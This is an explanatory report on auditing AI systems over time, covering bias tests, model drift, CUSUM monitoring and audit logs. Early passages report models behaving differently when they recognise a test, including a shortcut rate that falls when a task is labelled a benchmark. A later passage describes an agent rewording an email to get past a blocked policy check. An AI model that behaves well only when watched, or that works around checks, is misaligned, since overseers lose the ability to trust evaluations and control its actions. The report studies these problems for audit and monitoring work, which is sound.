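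The evidence on whether test recognition changes models' behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran models on an artificial task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that called the task part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's shortcut rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task. Ivanov quotes earlier research on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic suppressed an internal signal linked to test recognition and saw misaligned behaviour increase moderately. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that some open-weight models seem safer in tests when their output mentions being tested.

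However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which such statements had little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. These findings can all be right because they concern different models and tasks. Even Fable 5.1 and 5.2 responded very differently to the same sentence. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

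Outsiders have trouble measuring evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) searched models' written reasoning for signs of this suspicion. It found very few, but warns that this is only a lower bound, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down. *Propensity Inference* (2026) could check only some of its models, because their reasoning was often unavailable or available only as summaries. Anthropic has better access, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

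The hiring auditors had some protection because each CV reached the model in a separate request, so the model couldn't compare it with the same CV under another name. They could also have resubmitted real past applications through the firm's normal route and compared the new scores with the logged ones. A difference larger than the usual variation between runs would have given them a reason to doubt the test.

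### Why snapshot tests are still useful

A snapshot test can refute a claim of compliance even when it can't establish one. If the system had advanced 120 of 400 men but only 60 of 400 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 0.50, with an interval of about 0.38 to 0.66. Sampling error alone would poorly explain so large a gap. One confirmed invention is enough to refute a claim that the system never invents qualifications.

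The auditor still has to report how many tests they ran, since the chance of a false alarm grows with each test. A failure refutes a claim only if the claim covers the conditions of the test. A shortcut on peralice's artificial task doesn't establish how often Fable 5.2 takes shortcuts for customers.

Snapshot tests are also easy to repeat and compare. Another auditor could run the same 1,000 pairs of CVs on the same system to check the result, or the firm could run them on two versions of its prompt before choosing one. The test takes 2,000 short requests, which is much less work than collecting decisions and outcomes for months. But results are only comparable if the test conditions match. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that AI laboratories often report the same benchmark with different versions, tools or settings, and that small differences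 mean little when most scores are near the top.

Vadlamani and colleagues argue that tests before release give too narrow a view, and that auditors should continuously estimate the risk that a deployed system violates its criteria. This would help catch rare failures and unexpected uses, which a few hundred test cases can easily miss. But they acknowledge that in real use auditors may learn the correct answers late or never, and that ordinary decisions rarely isolate a single cause. The March auditors could change an applicant's name and keep everything else the same, but real applications under different names usually differ in other ways too.

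## How long a test result stays true

The bias ratio of 0.92 described the hiring firm's system on 1 March, but the regulator is asking about 20 August and November. Facchini uses the term "temporal validity" for the period in which a result still accurately describes what the audited model name returns. The auditors couldn't have put an expiry date on their report, because the end of that period depended on changes nobody had made yet. The best evidence on how long such results last comes from researchers who repeated the same test later.

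### Early evidence from ChatGPT

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. Half of the numbers were prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so its accuracy was close to chance.

GPT-4's lower score may reflect a change in how it responded to the prompt rather than a loss of arithmetic ability. The prompt asked it to reason step by step, and the March version did so, in answers that averaged 638 characters. The June version skipped the reasoning and typically replied with a single word. Without the request for reasoning, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Accuracy therefore fell by 33 percentage points when the prompt asked for reasoning and by fewer than nine when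 it didn't. GPT-3.5 improved on the task over the same months, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

A score can also change and then return to about where it started. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT on a test of recognising emotions in text. The model's score rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July, then fell to 25.10% in September. Someone who tested only in June and September would have seen almost no change.

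### One audit, repeated after a year

Facchini asked how such changes affect an audit result that someone already relies on. Facchini ran the venture-investing test (described earlier) on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026, and on 18 and 19 October 2026.

The pitch, for an AI language-learning tool, was word for word the same in both Septembers, and only the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names included three women's and three men's names from each of six groups (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma). The universities were three elite ones (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and a less prestigious one from each of the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Pairing each name with each university made 216 profiles. In each run, a model judged every profile 25 times, which took 5,400 calls. The whole study took 46 runs and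 248,400 calls.

By September 2026, three of the four models from the first round were no longer available. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used to test it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the pinned name gpt-4.1-2025-04-14.

GPT-4.1 always invested, so any bias showed up in the amount. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average, and a year later €12,966 more. Facchini divides such differences by the standard deviation of the amounts, which gives these effects:

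| Effect on amount invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman's name | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The study measured nine effects, and a joint test found that their overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, differences this large would appear in only about one comparison in 200.

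Identifying which effects changed is harder. If every call counts as a separate observation, the fall in the elite-university effect is statistically significant after a correction for testing nine effects (p = 0.029). But the 5,400 calls used only 36 names, and an auditor usually wants a conclusion that would hold for other names too. When Facchini treated the names as the independent units, no change in any single effect was significant after the correction, and the p-value for the fall in the elite-university effect rose to 0.585.

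The October run gives a rough idea of ordinary variation. The elite-university effect changed ten times as much over the year as in the following five weeks, which suggests the difference over the year is real. The effect of a woman's name changed about as much in those five weeks as over the year, so its apparent rise could easily be noise.

Whether the 2025 result was still usable also depended on how precise it needed to be. Facchini could rule out a change of 0.20 or more in the elite-university effect, but could not rule out a change that large in the effect of a French name. The old result was still good enough for a fund that only wanted to know whether GPT-4.1 favoured elite founders, but a fund that subtracted €16,950 from every elite founder's amount to correct for the bias would have overcorrected by about €4,000.

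### How a bias moved when the model was replaced

When a provider withdraws a model, organisations that use it often switch to the same provider's newer one. Facchini compared each of the four original models with its successor and found that the pattern of effects had changed in every pair. The change was clearest for DeepSeek, where the bias moved from the amount invested to the decision whether to invest.

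DeepSeek-V3.1 invested in about 62% of elite founders and 55% of the others, and it gave the elite founders it funded €30,435 more. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, invested in about 91% of elite founders and 57% of the others, while the difference in amount among those it funded shrank to €9,403. If each refusal counts as zero euros, the average gap between elite and other founders more than doubled, from €31,421 to €75,055. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the bias had fallen by about two thirds.

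The choice of measure matters for Mistral as well. Between its old and new models, the standardised effect of an elite university rose from 0.23 to 0.51, while the gap in euros fell from €24,084 to €19,691. The standardised effect rose because the new model's amounts varied much less. An auditor should therefore fix the measure before comparing two dates, and report the parts as well as the total.

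These comparisons don't isolate the effect of replacing a model, because the old model's results for DeepSeek, Google and Mistral were a year older than the new one's. Facchini could test both OpenAI models on the same day, and the change in the elite-university effect between them was no longer statistically significant after correction.

The direction of the bias was far more stable than its size. Models from all five providers in the study, including Anthropic, favoured elite founders in all 16 runs on the original pitch. In October, Facchini also tested six models on six different pitches, and the preference held in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions were all from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

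Some effects changed within five weeks. The elite-university effect in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 between September and October, although the model name stayed the same in both the requests and the responses. In GPT-5.6 Sol the effect halved from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already varied between 0.27 and 0.42 across the two halves of the September run. Facchini attributes the GPT-5.6 Sol result to instability in the model. Some models give noticeably different results on the same day, so a difference between two dates is not necessarily drift.

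### What providers promise

To find out whether a customer could see such changes coming, Facchini read the public documentation and terms of six companies in October 2026 and classified 43 passages. The five that provided or hosted the original models or Claude differed widely in the notice they promised before retiring a generally available model:

| Company | Minimum notice stated | Example |
|---|---|---|
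| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months, with shutdown set for 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1: no retirement before September 2027 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: documents give only the removal date |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months |

Customers got half the stated notice in the two cases where Facchini could compare a provider's promise with what happened. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4.1. Providers can also edit these policies, and none of the contracts guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes.

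A redirect to another model is easier to overlook than a retirement, which eventually makes requests fail. From 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced this in its changelog. Software that used the old name kept working, and the responses contained no notice of the switch.

Customers get less warning of version drift, such as the change in May in the hiring example. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Anthropic promises that a pinned version will stay the same, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. On 1 July 2026, it redeployed Fable 5 with the same weights but a new safety filter. For GPT-4.1, by contrast, no document gives the date of a change that could explain the new pattern of effects.

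One person classified the passages, with help from a language model, and checked them against the originals. Large customers may also have private contracts with better terms, and the hiring firm should ask for them.

### Evidence anchoring

Under Facchini's theory of "evidence anchoring", how long an audit result stays true depends on whether the property belongs to a single model or a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. A bias that a firm introduced with a badly worded prompt will probably disappear when the firm replaces the prompt, but a bias that many models learned from similar data is likely to reappear in a successor. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the audited version for as long as it likes.

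A bias may persist from one hosted model to the next, while the customer's audit evidence covers only one of them. The customer remains responsible for the system but can't tell from the audit report or the model's responses when that evidence stopped applying.

Facchini suggests that auditors could test a property across a provider's successive models, so that the finding would outlast any one model. Facchini also suggests an alternative, in which providers give customers back some control by keeping pinned versions stable, giving binding notice and naming the exact version on every response.

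An audit of the whole class can show what to look for, but it would not settle most compliance questions, because a regulator would still need a measurement of the model in use. Across Facchini's 16 runs, the elite-university effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. If every hiring model favoured men, one might have a selection ratio of 0.95 and another 0.75, and only the first would meet the four-fifths criterion.

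Facchini acknowledges several weaknesses in the evidence for the theory:

- Each model had only one repeat run after five weeks, too few to estimate its normal variation. Facchini can't say whether Claude's change was a lasting step or noise.
- In 2025, the software did not save the model name that came back with each response. For GPT-4.1, the collection code is the only evidence of which model answered. OpenAI might even have replaced the model behind the pinned name, so the study establishes that the responses changed, but not why.
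- Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. Those rounds can show that the theory fits, but they are not an independent test of it.

The study also used unvalidated names and covers only one task. An elite degree isn't a legally protected characteristic, and Facchini doesn't claim that favouring it is unfair. The study provides stronger evidence that a carefully measured result can go out of date within a year than of how often this happens.

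### Updates that preserve the audited result

An auditor could work out in advance which changes to a system would leave a test result true. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) develops a mathematical theory of this for group fairness.

Ajarra and Basu contrast their method with a 2022 method by Yan and Zhang, in which the auditor picks a set of test cases and the owner promises not to change the model's answers to them. The set has to be so informative that it almost determines the entire model, which leaves little room for any update. Ajarra and Basu let the answers change, provided the audited property stays the same.

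Their main property is statistical parity, the absolute difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. For a hiring system $f$, where $f(x)=1$ means that it advances applicant $x$, this is

$$\mu(f)=\left|P(f(x)=1\mid \text{woman})-P(f(x)=1\mid \text{man})\right|$$

In the March test, the system advanced 46% of CVs under women's names and 50% under men's. The difference between these rates was 0.04, and a smaller difference is fairer.

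The owner tells the auditor which models it might switch to. Suppose the hiring firm is considering three new prompts, and the auditor measures parity values of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.12. If the auditor allows a margin of 0.02 around the audited value, the firm can switch to either of the first two prompts and the March result still applies. Ajarra and Basu call the set of acceptable updates the "prospect class".

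The paper defines two levels of success. A class of possible updates is *weakly auditable* if, for any margin $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, a finite sample is enough to find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, one model whose parity is within $\epsilon$ of the best match the class offers. It is *strongly auditable* if the auditor can identify exactly which models preserve the property. In the example, weak auditing would give the firm one safe prompt, while strong auditing would give it both safe prompts and rule out the third.

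Whether this is possible depends on how varied the class is:

- Any finite class is both weakly and strongly auditable. The firm's three prompts are one.
- An infinite class is weakly auditable if its "SP dimension" is finite. This is a measure of how many different patterns of treatment between groups the class can produce. It ignores differences that leave parity unchanged, such as advancing one woman instead of another.
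- Finding every acceptable model in an infinite class is much harder. Ajarra and Basu instead sample models from the class and estimate what share of them preserve the property.
- A class with infinite VC dimension is not auditable in either sense. VC dimension is the largest number of cases that a class of models can label in every possible way, so with an infinite one, no sample of decisions limits what a model could do on the next case.

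Real models have a finite number of parameters, and Ajarra and Basu place them on the auditable side of that line. But finite can still mean expensive. Their bound for weak auditing of a finite class grows as

$$\frac{18}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{8N}{\delta}$$

where $N$ is the number of possible models. Taken literally, for 20 candidate prompts, a margin of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, this is about 58,000 decisions. Ten times as many prompts would raise it only to about 75,000, but halving the margin would quadruple it. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a practical test of three prompts could use far fewer.

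In experiments, they started from a simple statistical model and considered replacing it with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled cases, their estimates of parity were off by about 0.02 on COMPAS data and 0.008 on student performance data. They leave language models to future work.

The auditor also has to choose the right property to preserve. If a new prompt made the system much stricter, so that it advanced 10% of women and 14% of men, parity would still be 0.04. But the ratio would be 0.10/0.14, or 0.71, so the firm would fail the four-fifths criterion. The theory also covers other properties, so the auditor should use the one that the criterion uses.

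This approach would suit a planned edit like the one of 10 June, because the firm could show the auditor its draft prompts. It wouldn't cover the provider's change in May unless the provider had described the possible changes beforehand. For unannounced changes, the firm has to watch the system's behaviour.

### Measuring movement between tests

*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) describes how to monitor a model that updates its own weights during use. The method compares outputs, so a firm could adapt it to a system whose prompt or memory changes.

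When the auditor first validates the model, the auditor and the owner agree on a fixed set of reference inputs and save the probabilities that the model gives to each possible output. Later they repeat the inputs and measure how far the probabilities have moved. For one input, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the validated model and the current one is

$$D(p_0\,\|\,p_t)=\sum_y p_0(y)\log\frac{p_0(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

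where $p_0(y)$ is the validated model's probability of output $y$ and $p_t(y)$ is the current one. If the model used to advance a certain reference CV with probability 0.60 and now does so with probability 0.55, the divergence is about 0.005. If the probability has fallen to 0.50, the divergence is about 0.020, so a shift twice as large gives roughly four times the divergence. A firm that can't see the probabilities could estimate them by submitting each CV many times.

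Nagaraj measures outputs because the size of a change in the weights is a poor predictor of its effect. In one simulation, two changes had the same size but different directions, and one produced about 2.3 times as much divergence as the other.

Saving a record after every update would be impractical for a large model. Nagaraj adds up the divergence between successive states and writes a log entry only when the total since the last entry passes a threshold. Each entry holds the time, the total divergence and a hash of the weights. In simulations of 500 updates, a model that never changed produced no entries, one that changed slowly produced 29, and one that changed quickly produced 128. The simulated model had only 24 adjustable numbers, so these results confirm that the rule works as intended but don't show how well it would work on a language model.

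Nagaraj points out that the running total measures activity rather than distance from the validated model. Suppose the reference CV's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.50 in ten steps of 0.01. Each step has a divergence of about 0.0002, so the total is about 0.002. Comparing the first and last states directly gives about 0.02. A model that moves back and forth can instead have a large total and no lasting change. To check whether the March result still holds, an auditor should therefore also compare the current system's outputs directly with those saved in March.

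Nagaraj proves that monitoring of this kind, at any finite resolution, misses some sufficiently small changes to the weights, though the proof doesn't establish how small. Nagaraj concludes that monitoring can reduce the need for periodic direct audits but can't replace them.

### A CUSUM alarm worked by hand

Someone has to decide when a monitor's numbers have moved far enough to matter. If the firm investigates every bad week, it will waste time on noise, but a small lasting change may never produce an alarming week. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, can detect such a change by adding up small deviations.

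Suppose the hiring firm tests a fresh set of 1,000 pairs of CVs every week from early April. While nothing changes, the ratio averages 0.92 with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Let $z_i$ be the number of standard deviations by which week $i$'s ratio falls below 0.92. The chart starts at zero and follows the rule

$$C_i=\max(0,\ C_{i-1}+z_i-k)$$

The firm subtracts the allowance $k=0.5$ each week so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate, and raises an alarm when $C_i$ exceeds the threshold $h=4$. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that an allowance of half the shift one wants to catch gives the shortest average delay in detecting it for a given rate of false alarms. An allowance of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation.

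Now suppose the provider's change at the start of May, in week 5, lowers the true ratio to 0.90 and nothing else affects it.

| Week | Ratio | $z_i$ | Calculation | $C_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | −0.5 | 0 − 0.5 − 0.5, below zero | 0 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.93 | −0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5, below zero | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
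| 6 | 0.88 | 2.0 | 0.5 + 2.0 − 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 2.0 + 0.5 − 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 2.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 1.5 | 2.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.0 | 3.5 + 0.0 − 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 3.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 1.5 | 3.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 | **4.5: alarm** |

The alarm comes in the eighth week after the change, which is about the average delay for a lasting shift of one standard deviation at these settings. No single week stood out, and the week before the alarm had the same ratio as week 3, when nothing was wrong. The chart was last at zero in week 4, so the firm would first look for a change around the beginning of May.

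The alarm means that 0.92 is no longer a good description of the ratio. A ratio of 0.90 is still well above the criterion of 0.80, so the firm has time to find out why the ratio changed before it falls further. In this case the firm would have known about the change by late June, two months before it rejected the applicant.

If nothing changed, this one-sided chart would raise a false alarm about once every 340 weeks. A threshold of 5 would make false alarms nearly three times rarer, but the average delay in detecting the same shift would rise to 10.38 periods, according to SigmaXL, a statistical software company. The delay is counted in periods, so a firm that tested monthly would wait about eight months for the alarm in the example.

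Nagaraj applies the chart to the divergence between successive states of a model and uses two thresholds. If the divergence reached the lower threshold, the owner would run 24 hours of extra tests, and if it reached the higher one, a person would have to approve the change. Nagaraj suggests setting the lower threshold to give about one false alarm every 250 business days.

### Testing the monitor

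A monitoring chart that shows no change is reassuring only if the monitor would have detected a change that mattered. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends three checks. The tester first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, then changes a copy by a known amount to see whether the monitor detects the change. Finally, the tester states the smallest change the monitor can reliably detect. The hiring firm could do the first two checks by running its test twice on one day and then adding an openly biased instruction to a test copy of its prompt.

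The paper's experiment shows why the second check is worth doing. Two small models were retrained on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested for changes in behaviour such as self-interest and compliance with harmful requests. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning off, its answers worsened steadily as the share of harmful examples grew, but with reasoning on, they looked no different from those of a copy trained on correct advice until 90% of the examples were harmful. A firm that monitors the model with reasoning on could miss a change that appears when someone turns reasoning off to save money.

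Even in simulations, where researchers know exactly when the drift occurs, monitors vary in how much they catch. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) reports 810 trials in which a monitor for a trading system detected the drift every time. In another 810 trials, a monitor for a fraud detection system caught 79% of drifts and did worst when the drift was weak.

### When to test again

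The laws covered earlier mostly require new tests by date or after a significant change. A firm that wants its evidence to stay current can use either trigger, or wait for an alarm. At 2,000 requests for a full test, the hiring firm's options would compare roughly like this:

| Trigger for a new test | Requests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar, once a year | 2,000 a year | The result can be out of date for most of the year |
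| A known change | 2,000 per change | Misses unannounced changes and the gradual growth of the memory |
| An alarm from weekly checks | 104,000 a year, plus 2,000 per alarm | Slow to catch small shifts, and blind to anything the check doesn't measure |

A yearly test is cheap and easy to plan, but some hosted models change more often than that. Chauvin and colleagues tracked model endpoints and found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 42% chance ($e^{-0.86}$) of going a full year without one. The rate varies widely between providers and doesn't include the firm's own edits, and many changes would have no effect on bias.

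Testing after each change focuses effort where the risk is, and Facchini favours it over testing at fixed intervals. Under this approach, organisations would treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed version identifier as a reason to audit again, and providers would have to announce these events.

Alarms can also catch unannounced changes that affect the ratio. The requests are cheap, but the firm also needs someone to keep the test running and investigate when the chart crosses the threshold. It could save money by using 250 pairs of CVs a week instead of 1,000, which would cut the number of requests to 26,000 a year. But the standard deviation would double to about 0.04, so a fall from 0.92 to 0.90 would be half a standard deviation, and the average delay before an alarm at the same settings would grow from about eight weeks to 27.

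*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes replacing occasional assessments with continuous ones, and calls it a "compliance fiction" to assume that a system that passed on one date still complies later. Dussert's software uses small language models as judges to score live responses against legal criteria. It blocks models that score too low and refers disagreements between the judges to a person. But the scores are too unreliable to replace an audit. On 49 cases with annotated answers, the four judges agreed with the annotations only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points.

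The hiring firm's weekly check avoids this problem because it only counts the CVs the system advances. Its weakness is that the firm runs it, choosing the CVs, setting the threshold and deciding what to do about an alarm. A yearly test by an outside auditor would therefore be useful even if the weekly check raised no alarms, especially if the auditor brought new CVs and tested whether the check responds to a known change.

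## Reconstructing what the system did from its logs

The hiring firm's weekly checks measure how its system treats applicants on average, but the rejected applicant is asking about one decision. The regulator has to answer from what the firm recorded on 20 August. The firm's output log gives the time, the model's name and the score of 41. From these, the regulator can confirm that the system recommended rejection, but not much else.

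### A record of one rejection

A fuller record of the rejection might look like this. The last column gives a question that nobody could answer without the field in that row.

| Field | Entry for application 5512 | Question lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input, with times | CV received 18 August; copy sent to the model at 10:42:04, without photo or birth date | Did the filter work on this CV? |
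| Retrieved documents | Description of vacancy 88, edition of 12 August | Which job requirements did the system apply? |
| Memory entries read | Comments 140, 388 and 512, with text, author and date | Did remarks about other candidates reach the model? |
| Model and configuration | M-1 requested and reported; prompt of 10 June; filter of 20 January; randomness 0.2 | How did the setup differ from the one the auditors tested in March? |
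| Tool calls | Memory search for "career gap", 3 results; vacancy lookup, 1 result; no errors or retries | Why did the model see these comments and not others? |
| Output | Score 41, do not advance; reasoning "little recent experience" | What did the system recommend? |
| Human approval | Recruiter 6 approved at 10:55:30, saw the score and reasoning, did not open the CV | Did anyone check the application before the firm rejected it? |

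The log needs the text of the three comments, not just their numbers, because people can edit the memory later. Every entry also needs the request number, 7731, so that an auditor can tell which memory search belonged to which score if the system scored several applications at once.

### Logged actions and recoverable ones

*Auditable Agents* sets out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on what an AI agent did:

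- **Action recoverability:** the record shows what the agent did in enough detail to reconstruct it.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** it includes every phase of the run, such as retries, approvals and handoffs.
- **Policy checkability:** it contains the facts needed to decide whether the agent kept to a given rule.
- **Responsibility attribution:** it connects each action to whoever asked for it, through any other agents or tools in between.
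- **Evidence integrity:** nobody can quietly alter it.

A log can mention an action without giving enough detail to reconstruct it. For example, it may show that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the data returned. The paper separately measures coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity, the average share of necessary fields recorded for those actions. Suppose the hiring firm must account for four actions (the memory search, the vacancy lookup, the model call and the approval), each with five necessary fields. A log that lists all four but records only the time and type of each has 100% coverage (4/4) and 40% fidelity (2/5).

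Lifecycle coverage matters when the final action looks innocent. In another of the paper's examples, an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The log doesn't show that a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt, that the agent changed the text, and that a person approved the second version. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from a successful attempt to get around the check.

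A gap in the logs can also be ambiguous. If the record of a rejected application shows no sign-off, either nobody signed off on the rejection or the software failed to record the sign-off. *Auditable Agents* suggests that software may need to mark the start and end of each phase, but it leaves the problem open.

The paper also proves a result about missing fields. An auditor who checks a rule against a record can find that the system complied, find that it violated the rule, or be unable to decide. Let $F$ be the set of fields that the rule requires, and $R$ the set of fields that the auditor can recover from all the relevant entries. The rule is decidable only if

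$$F \subseteq R$$

Suppose the firm requires a trained recruiter to approve every rejection before the firm emails the applicant. $F$ then contains the approver, the time of approval, the approver's training and the time of the email. If the software never records training, $F$ is not contained in $R$, however many entries the log has.

*Auditable Agents* concedes that this is not a deep result. It is also slightly too strong for a rule like this one. If the record shows that nobody approved a rejection, the firm broke the rule whether or not the log mentions training. Without the missing field, the auditor can't confirm compliance but may still be able to prove a violation.

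### How hard such records are to keep

The paper supports its position with three sets of results, all from tools the researchers built. To assess current practice, they scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects for weaknesses. The scanner reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it, and the researchers reason that such systems are unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

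This evidence is indirect because the scan didn't examine anyone's logs. The raw count may also be too high, since a later version of the scanner classed 615 of its 680 findings in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, as likely false positives.

Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, checks each tool call against the operator's rules and keeps a signed record of the arguments, the output and the decision. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds across 1,000 calls, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records show which agent made each call, but not always who or what delegated the task to that agent.

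Some evidence can survive without logs. In a method called implicit execution tracing, each agent in a team leaves a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words, which an auditor with the right key can detect. In teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the correct agent. After the researchers removed every agent identifier, the method's agent-level accuracy was only about 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives.

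The pattern has to be in place before anything goes wrong. It can show which agent wrote a passage but not what that agent had read, so the regulator could not use it to find out which recruiters' comments reached M-1. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet fully audited one deployed system under all five conditions.

### What studies of trading agents record

Financial firms have long had to reconstruct their trades, so one might expect good records from AI agents that trade. Ren and colleagues reviewed the research on such agents and listed ten signals that a reviewer would want. From most to least commonly recorded, they are:

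1. The agent's reasoning and stated confidence
2. Inputs, with the time each became available
3. Model version and configuration
4. Messages between agents
5. Repeated evaluation as outcomes arrive
6. Changes to memory, beliefs and holdings
7. The intention and authorisation behind each order
8. Human approvals and overrides
9. Records from outside, such as a broker's
10. Repeat runs on identical inputs

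Only a few studies record any one of the last four signals, which connect a decision to its authorisation and its consequences.

The survey also ranks evidence from weakest to strongest, much as a financial auditor would: the agent's own account; internal records, such as order and memory logs; repeat runs and stress tests; inspection of the model itself; and confirmation from outside.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the ranking with a fictional trade. An agent reads an altered headline about an upgrade for the chipmaker NVIDIA and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It orders 2,000 shares on Day 3 and 1,000 more on Day 5. The agent's count is 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800 because the broker filled only 800 shares of the second order.

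In the hiring example, "little recent experience" is an explanation the model generated, and the firm's trace is an internal record. The rejection email in the applicant's inbox is the best evidence of what the firm sent and when, because it comes from outside the firm's files.

According to the survey, a full reconstruction needs five elements: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from order to intention, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. None of the studies it reviews records all five, and the closest record three. In one of these, the agent proposes each trade in a fixed format, and separate software checks the trader's authority and any approvals before issuing a one-time token for that exact trade. In a test, the software accepted none of 36 unauthorised actions, whereas an agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. The design leaves a good record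 of who allowed each trade, but not of the reasoning that led to it.

These findings cover only published research, and trading firms may keep better logs privately. One person coded the studies, often from summaries, and the survey calls the codes provisional.

Linked records let a reviewer trace an action back to its source, then forward to other actions that relied on the same source. In the NVIDIA example, a reviewer investigating a loss on Day 9 traces the Day 5 order back to the stored belief and the headline, then looks for other orders that relied on that belief. This search finds the Day 3 order and rules out a bond trade on Day 4. The regulator could do the same with comment 140, about career gaps, and list every applicant the system scored after reading it.

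Most of those applicants will probably never complain. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers manipulated trading agents' decisions, and the median loss from a successful attack was zero. A review that began only after a loss would have missed many of the compromised decisions.

### Locating the step that went wrong

Even with a full trace, someone has to find the step that caused the failure. Researchers test how well software can do this on collections of failed runs, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. One benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures by teams of AI agents. Ren and colleagues report that the best method in the original 2025 study identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

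Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to work out which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one of the failed runs, an agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the team gave a wrong count at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. With the best of three models, it identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When cases and the exact step in 52.7%.

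The gain is smaller for a reviewer who only needs to know where to start reading. The method came within three steps of the correct step in 71.7% of cases, compared with 68.5% for the simplest alternative, which gives the same model the whole trace at once.

Scores are higher still on a later benchmark, Who&When Pro. On 300 of its text runs, Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 80.3% of cases. Much of the improvement comes from the benchmark, because the simple method's score also rose, from 17.9% to 69.7%. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the creators of Who&When Pro made each failure by inserting one error into a successful run, and kept only the runs in which this changed the outcome. A real failure may involve several errors, none of them deliberately inserted. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the benchmark's single-agent runs because methods already locate almost all the errors in them.

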